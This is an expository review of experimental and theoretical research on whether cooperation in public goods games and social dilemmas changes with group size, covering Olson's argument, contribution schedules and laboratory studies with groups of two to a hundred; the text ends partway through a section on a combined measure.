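# Does cooperation depend on group size? Whether people use the same strategy in groups of different sizes

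## What it means to use the same strategy in groups of different sizes

Economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists all use "cooperating" to mean giving something up so that others benefit. People face this choice in groups of many sizes. Suppose Marta does her half of the cleaning in a flat she shares with one flatmate, and also belongs to a garden club whose forty members are all supposed to help with the weeding. In many mathematical models of cooperation, her behaviour at home would help predict whether she weeds, because each player has one strategy and uses it in every group, whatever its size. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, but only once it is clear what counts as using the same strategy in two groups of different sizes.

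### The dilemma and the game

Both the cleaning and the weeding can be social dilemmas. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) defines a social dilemma as a situation in which each person gets a higher payoff by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all are better off if all cooperate than if none does. One of its examples is pollution alerts in Eugene, Oregon, when residents were asked to walk or cycle. One car adds almost nothing to the smog, so each resident did better by driving, but if everyone drove, they all breathed worse air than if they had all walked.

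The flat and the club differ in much besides size. A flatmate sees the dirty sink, while club members may not know each other's names, and an hour of weeding is a different thing from an hour of scrubbing. To get rid of such differences, experimenters use the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some tokens and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pool. The pool pays every member the same amount, including those who put nothing in. In the linear version, which is the usual one, each member earns

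payoff = endowment − own contribution + MPCR × total contributions

where MPCR stands for marginal per capita return: what each member, the contributor included, receives from one contributed token. The total includes the member's own contribution.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, used groups of four, an endowment of 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4. A member who contributes a token gets 0.4 back, a loss of 0.6, whatever the other three do. But the token returns 0.4 to each of the four members, or 1.6 in all. This total is the group return, the MPCR times the number of members. If all four keep everything, each ends with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three contribute everything and the fourth keeps everything, the three get 24 each and the fourth gets 44. In general, the linear game is a social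 dilemma when the MPCR is below 1, so that the contributor loses by contributing, and the group return is above 1, so that the group gains.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only their own. If people care only about their own tokens, the public goods game has one Nash equilibrium, in which everybody contributes zero. In this game, a player does not need to guess correctly what the others will do, because contributing zero is the best reply to any choices they make.

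Real players do contribute. The 44 students in the experiment of Fischbacher and colleagues gave 6.7 of their 20 tokens on average, in a game they knew they would play only once. Dawes had already offered a way to think about this by separating the payoffs of a situation from what people value. Someone who cares about the others' earnings, or about doing the decent thing, can face the payoffs of a social dilemma without experiencing it as one. This matters a good deal for the question of group size, because if everyone were selfish, everyone would contribute nothing in any linear game that is a dilemma, whether the group had two members or forty, and there would be little to study about the effect of size.

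### Action, schedule and plan

In the simplest sense, people use the same strategy if they take the same action in groups of every size. An action is what a person does in one decision, such as contributing 5 tokens or none. In this sense, Marta uses the same strategy if she contributes 5 tokens both in a pair and in a group of forty. If the endowment stays fixed, an experimenter can compare the two contributions directly. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to compare actions such as weeding for a few hours and doing half the cleaning.

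A person can also have a rule for responding to others, and keep the same rule while their actions change. Fischbacher and colleagues set out to measure such rules. They asked each student for an ordinary contribution and for a table with 21 entries, giving the number of tokens the student would contribute if the other three gave 0 on average, if they gave 1, and so on up to 20. The completed table is called a contribution schedule, and asking for a schedule instead of a single action is called the strategy method.

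The students had a reason to take the table seriously, because it could determine what they contributed. In each group, a random draw picked one member whose table would replace their ordinary contribution. The other three gave their ordinary contributions. Suppose those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens. Their average is 6, so the computer looks up the fourth member's entry for 6. If the entry is 5, the fourth member contributes 5 and the pool holds 23 tokens.

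Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, whose schedules rose with what the others contributed. Most of these schedules rose a little less steeply than full matching would require. Thirteen students were free riders, who entered zero in all 21 places. Six had schedules that rose up to about 10 tokens and then fell. The term "free rider" here describes a whole schedule. One contribution of zero does not identify a free rider, because a conditional cooperator who expects nothing from the others may also give nothing.

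The table may not fully capture a rule for responding to people. In a 2016 experiment, Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that many participants submit rising schedules even when their partners are computers, which cannot benefit from anyone's generosity. Li and Noussair (2025) used the same method in *Conditional cooperation and group size* and acknowledged that their data may reflect some confusion, though they thought it modest at most.

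Suppose Marta takes part in a laboratory experiment with 20 tokens, once in a pair and once in a group of eight. Her rule is to contribute 80 percent of what she expects the others to give on average. She is wary of being paired with one stranger and expects 5 tokens from her partner, so she contributes 4. In the group of eight, she expects the others to give an average of 10, perhaps because she trusts that a few generous people will raise it, so she contributes 8. She follows the same rule in both groups, and her contribution doubles only because she expects more from the others.

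An observer who sees only the two contributions cannot tell this from a change of rule. The table shows three versions of Marta. In the second and third versions, her rule in the group of eight is to contribute 40 percent of the average.

| What differs between the groups | Expects in the pair | Gives in the pair | Expects in the group of eight | Gives in the group of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
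| Only her expectation | 5 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Only her schedule | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

In the last row, Marta gives 4 tokens each time, even though she now expects others to give more and is less willing to match them. Whether people give the same amount is therefore weak evidence of whether they follow the same rule.

To sort out such cases, we need to know the schedule and the expectation as well as the action. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, measured all three with 140 students in Zurich. The students filled in a schedule and also played ten rounds in groups of four that changed every round. In each round they contributed and guessed the other three's average contribution, with a small payment for accuracy. If a student's schedule had a 7 next to an average of 10, and the student now expected 10, the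 prediction was 7. Actual contributions rose with the predicted ones, but the students' beliefs also had an effect beyond what the schedules implied, so the schedules understated how strongly people responded to others. All the groups had four members, so this is not evidence about group size. It does suggest that the split between a rule and an expectation, which makes Marta easy to describe, holds only roughly for real people.

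Whether people keep "the same schedule" in groups of different sizes depends on how the others' contributions are measured. In the usual table, people respond to the average contribution of the others. Li and Noussair point out that in a pair this average is exactly what the partner gave, while in a larger group it is only a summary. An average of 10 may mean that everyone gave 10, or that half gave 20 and half gave nothing. The schedule could instead be based on the total. Suppose Marta fully matches the average. She would give 10 tokens if one partner gave 10, but only 1 if seven people gave 10 between them, because their average is about 1.4. Her response to the average is the same in both groups, but her response to the total is much smaller in the larger one. Both descriptions are correct, but experimenters have mostly used the average, so claims that people keep their schedule from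 one size to another are about how they respond to the average.

Game theorists use the word "strategy" even more broadly, to mean a complete plan for what a player will do in every situation that could arise. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, for instance, a strategy is a machine with a set of states, an action for each state, and rules for moving between states based on what the opponent did. A familiar example is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player who follows it may cooperate in one round and defect in the next without changing strategy.

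Such a plan can mention group size. "Give 8 tokens in a pair and 2 in any group of more than ten" is one strategy in this sense, and a person who follows it uses the same strategy in every group. But under this definition, no observation could show that a person had used two strategies, because whatever Marta does in the flat and in the club, a single plan could cover both. If "strategy" means a complete plan, the useful question is whether the plan is a size-dependent strategy, one that can prescribe different actions in groups of different sizes.

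### The claim about models

The claim to be tested comes from physicists and mathematicians who study how cooperation spreads through a population. Many of them now represent the population as a hypergraph, a network in which each link is a group and can join more than two players. Marta and her flatmate would be one link and the forty club members another. In *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Sadekar, Civilini and colleagues (2025) write that most models of games on hypergraphs give an agent the same strategy in groups of different sizes, and that empirical research shows people usually don't behave this way. They present a model in which an agent can act differently at each size.

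In the models they criticise, a strategy is about as simple as it can be. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example, and two of its four authors also wrote the 2025 paper. Each player has a single number, 1 for cooperation or 0 for defection, and plays by it in all their two-player and three-player games. The player has no schedule and no expectations. Such models assume the same action at every group size, so a person who contributes differently in a pair and in a crowd departs from them, whatever the reason.

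That makes the claim easier to establish than it may sound. Marta, in the first row of the table, contradicts the models even though she always responds to others in the same way. To repair the assumption, a modeller would also need to know whether people's rules or their expectations change with group size. A population of people like Marta, who keep one rule while their expectations shift, might behave quite differently from a population whose members have a separate rule for each size. Sadekar and colleagues justify their own model by noting that people behave differently in groups of different sizes, but this could be because their rules change or because their expectations do.

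### Comparing groups and comparing people

The common way to test whether people give different amounts in groups of different sizes is a between-subjects design, in which each person plays in only one size of group. Equal averages in this design don't show that individuals would give the same amount in both sizes. Suppose that 100 people play in pairs and give 6 tokens on average, and that another 100 play in groups of eight and also give 6. This could happen even if everyone's contribution depended on group size, with half of the population giving 4 tokens more in the larger group and the other half giving 4 fewer.

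If people were randomly assigned to group sizes, a difference between the averages means that size must have affected somebody, but it doesn't show whom or how many. An average rise of 2 tokens could come from everybody giving 2 more, or from one person in ten giving the full 20 instead of nothing. This doesn't matter for a question about averages, such as whether larger groups raise more per head. But the claim about models is about individuals, and in a between-subjects experiment each person plays in only one group size.

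In a within-subject design, the same people play in groups of different sizes, so each person's choices can be compared across sizes. Li and Noussair used this design with 66 undergraduates at the University of Arizona. Each student played in a group of two, a group of four and a group of eight, and each time gave both an ordinary contribution and a full schedule.

Testing the same people in groups of different sizes has its own problems. People may learn as they go, so a change in their behavior between the first group and the third could reflect practice. They may also want to look consistent, or take the change in size as a hint that they should respond to it. Li and Noussair varied the order of the sizes so that any drift over time would cancel out, put people into new groups each time, and didn't tell them the results until the end. These steps address drift and learning from results,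 but they do less about the wish to look consistent.

Contributions also vary randomly. Somebody who contributes 6 tokens in a pair and 8 in a group of eight might equally have contributed 6 and then 8 in two successive pairs. Before attributing a change to group size, we should know how much people vary when the size stays the same. There is a little evidence on this for schedules. Fischbacher and colleagues had their students fill in the table again in a questionnaire after the experiment, and the new tables were almost identical to the old. This is a modest check, because no money was at stake the second time and the students may simply have remembered their answers. Single contributions could well be less steady than schedules, because they also depend on a guess about other people, which can change.

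The ideal experiment would therefore record a person's action, schedule and expectation at each group size, and repeat at least one size. Li and Noussair recorded the actions and schedules, and worked out the expectations from them.

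## How payoffs change when a group grows

An experiment can't change the size of a group without also changing the marginal per capita return (MPCR), the group return, or both, because the group return is the MPCR times the number of members. For example, a group of four with an MPCR of 0.5 has a group return of 2. If the experimenter increases the group to forty members and keeps the MPCR at 0.5, the group return rises to 20. To keep the group return at 2, the experimenter has to cut the MPCR to 0.05.

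Isaac and Walker (1988) looked for a pure effect of group size by treating the marginal per capita return (MPCR) and the number of members as separate variables, and many later experimenters have held the MPCR constant for the same reason. This makes sense if people mainly consider what a contribution costs them, because a constant MPCR keeps that cost the same. But someone who cares about the whole group's earnings has a much better reason to contribute when each token produces 20 for the group instead of 2. Which quantity an experimenter should hold fixed therefore depends on what people care about, which is part of what the experiments are trying to find out.

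### Three ways to enlarge a group

Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, compared groups of 4 and 40, giving each participant 10 cents and keeping the MPCR at 0.5. If all four members contribute everything, the pool holds 40 cents and pays each of them 0.5 × 40 = 20 cents. With forty members, the pool holds 400 cents and pays each of them 200 cents. The temptation to withhold is the same in both groups, because a member who keeps the 10 cents gives up only the 5 cents they would have got back from the pool, and so ends up 5 cents better off whatever the others do.

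Contributing is also less risky in the large group. Each full contribution, including one's own, brings every member 5 cents, so a contributor needs only one other contributor to end up with the 10 cents that everybody would have had if nobody had contributed. That other contributor could be any of three people in the small group and any of thirty-nine in the large group.

In one of the two studies in *Using the Strategy Method and Elicited Beliefs to Explain Group Size*, Gächter and Marino Fages (2023) held the group return fixed instead. One value was 1.2, used in groups of 3 and 30 with 10 tokens for each member. Full cooperation pays 12 tokens each at both sizes, but the MPCR falls from 0.4 to 0.04, so each contributed token costs its giver 0.6 in the small group and 0.96 in the large one. The risk of contributing doesn't fall as the group grows, whereas it did with a fixed MPCR. To get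 the 10 tokens back, a contributor needs all three members of the small group to contribute everything, or at least 25 members of the large one.

In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, unlike both of these games, a cooperator gets nothing back from their own cooperation. Barcelo and Capraro let each person pay 10 cents to create a benefit of 30 cents, which the other members shared equally. In a pair, the partner gets all 30. In a group of eleven, each of the other ten gets 3. If everyone cooperates, each member receives 30/(N − 1) cents from each of the N − 1 others, for a total of 30, and has 20 left after paying the cost. That amount is the same at every group size, as is the 10 cents a person gains by withholding, but each person has a smaller effect on any other member as the group grows.

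| Game | Members | Each earns if all cooperate | Gain from withholding everything | One person's full cooperation gives each other member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game, MPCR 0.5 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Public goods game, MPCR 0.5 | 40 | 200 | 5 | 5 |
| Public goods game, group return 1.2 | 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 |
| Public goods game, group return 1.2 | 30 | 12 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| N-person prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
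| N-person prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 20 | 10 | 3 |

Barcelo and Capraro found that larger groups cooperated more in their public goods game but less in their prisoner's dilemma.

A fixed MPCR also restricts which group sizes an experimenter can compare. With an MPCR of 0.5, a pair has a group return of 1, so the two members gain nothing even if both contribute, and there is no dilemma. Comparing a pair with a larger group therefore requires an MPCR above 0.5. At 0.6, if everyone contributes 10 tokens, each member receives 12 tokens in a pair and 240 in a group of forty. People who give more in the larger group may be responding to the higher return rather than to group size itself.

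### A function for the benefit

Capraro and Barcelo (2015), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect*, describe such games with one function, β(Γ, N). It gives the benefit that each member receives when Γ of the N members cooperate. Each person either cooperates or defects, and cooperating costs c. A cooperator earns β(Γ, N) − c and a defector earns β(Γ, N). The game is a social dilemma if it meets two conditions:

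- Everybody does better when all cooperate than when nobody does: β(N, N) − c > β(0, N).
- Each person does better by defecting, however many others cooperate: β(Γ, N) − c < β(Γ − 1, N).

Put another way, the second condition requires that one more cooperator always raise the benefit to each member by less than c.

In the public goods game with an MPCR of 0.5, if people can contribute either all 10 cents or nothing, c is 10 and the benefit is 5Γ, not counting the starting endowment. This is the linear case. The benefit depends only on how many people cooperate, so adding members who don't cooperate doesn't reduce anyone's payoff. The first condition holds when 5N − 10 is above zero, so the group needs at least three members. The second holds because one more cooperator adds 5 to each member's benefit, which is less than 10.

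With a group return of 1.2 and the same all-or-nothing choice, each contribution of 10 creates 12, which is divided equally among all N members. If Γ members contribute, each member receives a benefit of 12Γ/N. As the group grows, each contribution still creates 12, but every member gets a smaller share of it.

The N-person prisoner's dilemma almost fits the same formula. Capraro and Barcelo treat it as a benefit that all members share, so a benefit of 30 cents gives 30Γ/N. In their earlier experiment, however, cooperators received no share of the benefit from their own contribution. The difference is small in a group of eleven, where that share would be about 2.7 cents, but large in a pair. A cooperator who paid 10 cents and got back half of 30 would profit, so there would be no dilemma. To describe the original game exactly, the cost must also vary with N.

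Benefits can also stop growing once enough people cooperate. Once a village well is deep enough, for example, more digging helps nobody. Capraro and Barcelo built a game in which everybody received 10 cents if nobody cooperated, and each cooperator, up to the tenth, added 5 cents to everyone's benefit. With Γ cooperators in a group of N, each person's benefit was β(Γ, N) = 10 + 5 × min(Γ, 10) cents. Cooperating cost 10 cents. If everyone cooperates, each person therefore earns 15 cents in a group of three and 50 cents in a group of ten or a hundred.

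The critical mass in this game is ten cooperators, so an eleventh loses 10 cents without helping anyone. A group of twenty earns a total of 1,000 cents if everyone cooperates. If only ten do, they earn 50 cents each and the others earn 60, for a total of 1,100. A member of a large group who expects at least ten others to cooperate may therefore defect out of concern for the group.

Some games with a critical mass don't meet the second condition. In the volunteer's dilemma, a single cooperator creates the whole benefit for everyone, and that benefit is worth more to the volunteer than what they give up to create it. A person who expects nobody else to volunteer therefore does better by volunteering. People are still tempted to leave the work to others, but defecting is the best choice only when someone else volunteers.

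Capraro and Barcelo suggest that β(N, N), the benefit to each member when everybody cooperates, could explain much of the disagreement among experiments. In their own experiments, cooperation rose with group size when β(N, N) grew in proportion to N, fell when it stayed constant, and rose and then fell when it grew up to a cap. β(N, N) could also change with N in many other ways. For example, they ask what would happen if β(Γ, N) were (Γ/N) × log₂(N + 1). Full cooperation would then give each member a benefit of 2 in a group of three, 3 in a group of seven and 4 in a group of fifteen. They doubt that ordinary participants would understand the rules of this game.

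β(N, N) leaves out some things that could matter to a participant. Full cooperation is worth the same at every size both in the public goods game with a fixed group return and in the prisoner's dilemma. But the personal cost of cooperating rises with size in the public goods game and stays at 10 in the prisoner's dilemma. If cooperation fell in both, it could fall for different reasons.

### Olson's argument that larger groups provide less

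The best-known claim about group size predates most of these experiments. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, which discusses trade unions, cartels and lobbies, the economist Olson (1965) concluded that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests." He rejected the common assumption that people who share an interest will act together to pursue it.

Olson's argument is about collective goods, which a group cannot feasibly withhold from any member once one member has them. He assumes that people are rational and self-interested, that each decides independently, and that nobody forces them to contribute or offers them a separate reward for doing so. Each person compares the cost of providing the good with their own share of the benefit. If C is the total cost, V the benefit to the whole group and F the fraction of that benefit that one member receives, that member would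 pay for the good alone when F × V > C, or equivalently when F > C/V.

Olson gives the example of property owners who want a tax rebate. Suppose a lobbying campaign costs $1,000 and would win $5,000 in rebates. With four owners holding equal shares, each would receive $1,250, so any of them would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With ten equal shares, each owner would receive $500 and none would pay for it alone. If one of the ten owned 30 percent of the property, that owner would receive $1,500 and would pay, and the other nine would benefit for free. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small.

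Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by paying the full cost of the shared benefit. In an "intermediate" group no member would, but members can notice whether others contribute and may respond, so the outcome is uncertain. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices whether any one person contributes. Olson expected such a group to provide nothing unless it punished those who didn't contribute or gave those who did a benefit that the others didn't get. He also thought large groups were at a disadvantage because any small subset of members gets too little of the benefit to act on behalf of everyone, and because the costs of organising rise with the number of people.

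In the linear public goods game, selfish players would give nothing in a group of any size, so none of this predicts an effect of size there. When members are equal, Olson's condition for a person to contribute alone is that the marginal per capita return (MPCR) exceeds 1, which is never true when the game is a dilemma. Experiments with this game can show how group size affects people who are willing to contribute at a loss, but they don't test Olson's claim that some small groups get the good because one member gains enough to provide it alone.

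### How a larger group can provide more

The rebate example assumed that the total stayed at $5,000 when the number of owners rose from four to ten. If a successful campaign instead gives every owner $1,250, the total for ten owners is $12,500. Each owner's fraction of the total still falls to a tenth, but each receives more than the $1,000 the campaign costs, so any of them would still pay for it.

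Olson acknowledged in a footnote that if the cost of a good stayed the same while millions of people joined the group, the person who had paid for it before would still have a reason to pay. He dismissed the case as "empirically trivial", and added that the group would get far less of the good than would be best for it. He also distinguished "exclusive" goods from "inclusive" ones. The high price that a cartel maintains is an exclusive good, because a new firm takes sales from the old ones. A tax cut is an inclusive good, and newcomers are welcome because they take little or nothing from the others.

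Olson concluded that larger groups fall further short of the best amount of a collective good and also provide less of it in absolute terms. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, used Olson's framework to show that the second conclusion is not generally true. In that framework, larger groups provide more of an inclusive good and less of an exclusive one.

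Marta's garden club is an example of how the two can differ. Suppose each member has 12 free hours a month, and their satisfaction is the hours they keep for themselves multiplied by the total hours everyone weeds. Someone gardening alone would weed for 6 hours and keep 6. If the others already weed for 4 hours, that person does best to add 4 more, making 8 in all. In general, each member does best to subtract the others' total from 12 and weed for half of the remainder. If everyone follows this rule, the hours settle at the values in the table.

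| Members | Hours each gives | Total hours | Total hours that would be best for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 66 |

When the club grows from two members to eleven, each person weeds for a quarter as long, but the garden gets more weeding in total. That total is a smaller share of the best amount, falling from two thirds to one sixth. A researcher would conclude that size harms cooperation if they measured hours per person, but that it helps if they measured the state of the garden.

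The total rises because people cut back by less than others give. When somebody else weeds for an hour, Marta is better off, as if she had become richer, and she takes part of the gain as free time and part as a tidier garden. Economists call this an income effect. She gives half an hour less for every hour that others add. Chamberlin pointed out that Olson had considered only the case in which people cut back by the full hour, so that the total would stay at 6 however many joined. Chamberlin also described an opposing "congestion" effect, which can reduce provision when additional members use up some of the good. A club of forty may have a worse garden than a club of ten if all forty members trample the lawn.

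McGuire studied the same problem in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1974). He assumed what economists call Cournot behavior, in which each person treats the others' contributions as given and chooses the best reply, as the gardeners do. In *Utility function, group size, and the aggregate provision of a pure public good* (1984), Okuguchi extended McGuire's model to people who, unlike the gardeners, have different preferences. Total provision still rises with the number of people, under an assumption about their preferences that Okuguchi considered reasonable.

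The gardeners all follow the same rule for responding to others, which is to give less when others give more. Their actions change only because the total given by others changes. In the experiment of Fischbacher and colleagues, however, half of the students had schedules in which they gave more when others gave more. The models of the 1970s show what follows if people act in their own interest. This is enough to answer Olson, who made the same assumption, but the models are a doubtful guide to what participants in experiments will do.

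A larger group can sometimes achieve more even when its members have to divide the benefit. Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled groups that compete for a prize, where each additional hour of effort is a greater burden on a person than the one before. If the burden is the square of the hours, one person who works 10 hours bears a burden of 100, while ten people who work an hour each bear a total burden of 10. When the burden rises at least this steeply, the larger group is more likely to win even if its members must split the whole prize. Esteban and Ray argue that a steeply rising burden fits campaigns that run on people's time better than campaigns that run on money from people who can easily borrow, because everyone has only 24 hours in a day.

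The sociologists Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, traced the disagreement to jointness of supply. A good has full jointness of supply if it costs the same however many people use it, as a bridge roughly does. They contrasted this with computer terminals shared by a university department. If half of the members want to work at once, a department of ten needs 5 terminals and a department of a hundred needs 50. One $500 terminal meets a fifth of the need in the small department and a fiftieth in the large one. It raises the buyer's own chance of using a computer by 0.1 in the small department and 0.01 in the large one. A person who considers only their own access would therefore buy a terminal only if they valued full access at more than $5,000 in the small department, or more than $50,000 in the large one. Olson's argument works for goods like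 these terminals, but Oliver and Marwell thought that few collective goods are like this.

Their contrasting example is a connection to BITNET, an early computer network, for which one user had to pay the whole fee. Suppose that one user in a hundred has enough money and interest to pay. The chance that a site with n users contains at least one such person is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10 percent for 10 users, about 63 percent for 100, and practically certain for 1,000. A larger site is more likely to include somebody who would pay at any site size, although nobody becomes more generous or more selfish as the site grows.

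Larger groups may need fewer contributors. Oliver and Marwell imagined a $125 software package and users willing to give $5 on average. If everybody would give exactly $5, it takes 25 people to buy the package, however many users there are. If a few would give much more, fewer people could buy it. For one such uneven distribution, Oliver and Marwell calculated that it would take 15 people in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000, because larger groups contain more of the rare big givers.

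They also mention power cuts. A power company usually gets more calls when a failure affects more households, although a smaller proportion of them may call. We can't tell from the number of calls whether a given person is less likely to call when the whole city is dark than when only their own street is.

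## Public goods worth the same to each member however large the group

Economists have mostly looked for an effect of group size in public goods games with a constant MPCR, where a larger group means only that more people benefit from each token. Nearly all of these studies used between-subjects designs, so their results describe averages, not individuals.

### Groups of four and ten

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group size effects in public goods provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 over ten rounds, some with a marginal per capita return (MPCR) of 0.3 and some with 0.75. They concluded that group size had no effect of its own. Members of larger groups contributed less only when the MPCR fell as the group grew.

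The data are less clear-cut than the conclusion suggests. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, recalculated the averages from the original records. At an MPCR of 0.75, groups of 4 contributed 50 percent of their tokens and groups of 10 contributed 46 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. At 0.3, groups of 4 contributed 13 percent and groups of 10 contributed 29 percent. Nosenzo and colleagues counted each group as a single observation, because people who play together for ten rounds react to each other and their contributions aren't independent. Even so, the difference at 0.3 was significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that a gap that wide would turn up in fewer than one comparison in twenty if size made no difference.

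Gächter and Marino Fages summarise the 1988 experiment as finding no effect of group size at a constant MPCR. This fairly describes Isaac and Walker's conclusion, but their data suggest a positive effect at the lower return. Isaac, Walker and Thomas had seen something similar in 1984, though with too few groups for a proper test. At an MPCR of 0.3, people who had played before contributed 12 percent in groups of 4 and 34 percent in groups of 10, while newcomers contributed 27 and 33 percent.

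### Groups of up to a hundred

Critics of the 1988 experiment said that ten people were not a large group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, therefore ran 87 groups of 4, 10, 40 or 100, with 1,908 members in all. They couldn't seat 100 people in a laboratory, and paying them would have been expensive. In most of the groups, students therefore had several days to log in and make each of their ten decisions, and earned up to 3 points towards a course grade out of 100 instead of money.

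At an MPCR of 0.3, groups of 4 contributed an average of 18 percent of their tokens, groups of 10 gave 26 percent, groups of 40 gave 44 percent and groups of 100 gave 40 percent. At 0.75, the averages ranged from 38 to 44 percent, with no clear trend by group size. Groups of 4 and 10 contributed much more at 0.75 than at 0.3, while groups of 40 and 100 contributed about the same at both.

These numbers are hard to interpret because a student who missed a round was counted as contributing nothing, as the instructions explained. In the groups of 100, between 35 and 45 percent of members missed each of the later rounds. If 40 percent of a group miss a round and the average contribution is 35 percent, the members who took part gave about 58 percent. In groups of 4 with an MPCR of 0.3, as many as 60 percent missed some of the later rounds. Part of the difference between small and large groups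 may therefore come from people not logging in. Isaac and colleagues considered a missed round a form of free riding, which is defensible, but missing a round isn't quite the same decision as logging in and keeping 50 tokens.

As a check on these results, three groups of 40 played for cash in a single session, at an MPCR of 0.3. Students at Indiana University and the University of Arizona played at the same time, and each session cost more than $900. These groups contributed even more than the groups playing for grade points, so the high contributions in large groups weren't due to the grades or the missed rounds. The three groups weren't fully independent, because the members of the third had all played in the first two.

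Isaac and colleagues also tried an MPCR of 0.03 in groups of 40, to see whether large groups would respond to the MPCR at all. A token returned 1.2 to the whole group, as it does in a group of 4 with an MPCR of 0.3. Contributions fell steeply over the ten rounds. In the one group that played for cash, they fell to about 5 percent by the fifth round and to zero in the last.

For *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016) recruited 1,110 people from the general population, not just students, to play over the internet in groups of 10, 40 or 100 with an MPCR of 0.3. In a linear game, efficiency rises with the share of tokens that people contribute. According to the summary published with their dataset, making a group four times as large raised efficiency by 6 percent, and making it ten times as large raised it by 10 percent.

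This effect was smaller than among the students and appeared only over successive rounds. It arose because contributors gave more. Gächter and Marino Fages note in their review that the share of people who gave nothing was about the same at every group size. This is limited evidence about whom group size affects.

### Pairs and small groups

Nosenzo and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 364 students in Nottingham, which included pairs at an MPCR of 0.75. Groups stayed together for ten rounds. Each member received 20 tokens a round and saw what each of the others had given. The table shows the percentage of tokens contributed.

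| MPCR | Members | First round | Last round | All ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 40 | 0.3 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 52 | 2.7 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 77 | 27 | 72 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 71 | 25 | 55 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 74 | 31 | 65 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 77 | 19 | 49 |

At the low return, groups of eight gave about twice as much as groups of four. They were already ahead in the first round, and contributions then declined in both. At the high return, by contrast, pairs gave 72 percent and groups of eight gave 49 percent, a difference significant at the 1 percent level. Against this trend, groups of three gave less than groups of four, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

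In the first round, people had not yet seen what the others would do. At the high return, people in pairs and people in groups of eight both gave 77 percent in that round. Giving in pairs then stayed fairly steady until a sharp drop in the last round, while giving in larger groups declined from early on. So at this return, being told that the group had eight members instead of two didn't change how much people gave at the start, and the later difference came from what happened inside the group.

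Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that group size has two opposing effects. A contributed token benefits more people in a larger group, which should raise contributions, but larger groups find it harder to keep cooperation going. At an MPCR of 0.75, people begin by giving most of what they have, so contributions can fall much further than they can rise. At 0.3, contributions start low, which leaves more room for a rise. This explanation fits their results well, but they proposed it after seeing them. They had expected the harmful effect to dominate only in very small groups, but they also found it between groups of four and eight.

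An experiment by Carpenter (2007) doesn't fit so easily. It compared groups of 5 and 10 whose members changed every round. Contributions rose with group size from 37 to 54 percent at an MPCR of 0.375, and from 50 to 70 percent at 0.75. Both rises were statistically significant with Carpenter's regression method, but neither was when Nosenzo and colleagues treated each session as one observation. The 2,100 decisions behind these averages come from only 13 independent sets of people, so a few unusual sessions could have a large influence. But the changing membership may have protected the larger groups by leaving less chance for cooperation to break down in any particular group.

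### Large groups with very low returns

A group of 100 with an MPCR of 0.3 turns each contributed token into 30. Few large groups outside the laboratory get such a high return, and Olson was thinking of people whose individual contributions nobody would notice. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, tested much lower returns. They linked laboratories at four German universities over the internet so that up to 100 students could play together for cash. A silent video link let the students see that the other rooms existed.

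Over the whole project, 5,160 students took part, each in one group that stayed together for ten rounds. In each round they received 120 euro cents, chose how much to contribute, and then saw the group's average. Eight groups played each combination of size and MPCR. The table shows the percentage contributed over all ten rounds in the groups of 20 or more.

| MPCR | 20 members | 30 members | 40 members | 60 members | 100 members |
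|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | – | – | – | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| 0.04 | – | 10.3 | 15.5 | 20.2 | 22.8 |
| 0.06 | 12.0 | 19.5 | 19.0 | 26.0 | – |
| 0.12 | – | 25.6 | 30.6 | – | – |

Contributions rise with group size in every row, except for one small dip between 30 and 40 members. At an MPCR of 0.04, the average doubles from 30 members to 60 but rises by less than 3 percentage points from 60 to 100. Small changes in the MPCR also matter a good deal. In groups of 100, two extra cents per euro raise the average from 13.4 to 22.8 percent.

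Weimann and colleagues compared these groups with groups of eight that had an MPCR of 0.25 and contributed 26.9 percent. The groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 didn't contribute significantly less, but with eight groups of each kind, the comparison could miss a moderate difference. Weimann and colleagues took their results as evidence against the view, which they attribute to Olson, that a large group with an MPCR close to zero is unlikely to provide a public good.

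The strength of that evidence depends on the round. In groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.02, people gave 32 percent at first but only 3.7 percent by the tenth round. Contributions can collapse in small groups too. The four-person groups in Nottingham ended at 0.3 percent with a much higher MPCR, so the low final figure in the large groups doesn't by itself show that Olson was about right.

### The gain from cooperation as a single number

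The results so far seem to need both the group's size and the MPCR to explain them. Weimann and colleagues proposed to combine the two in one measure:

d = MPCR − 1/n

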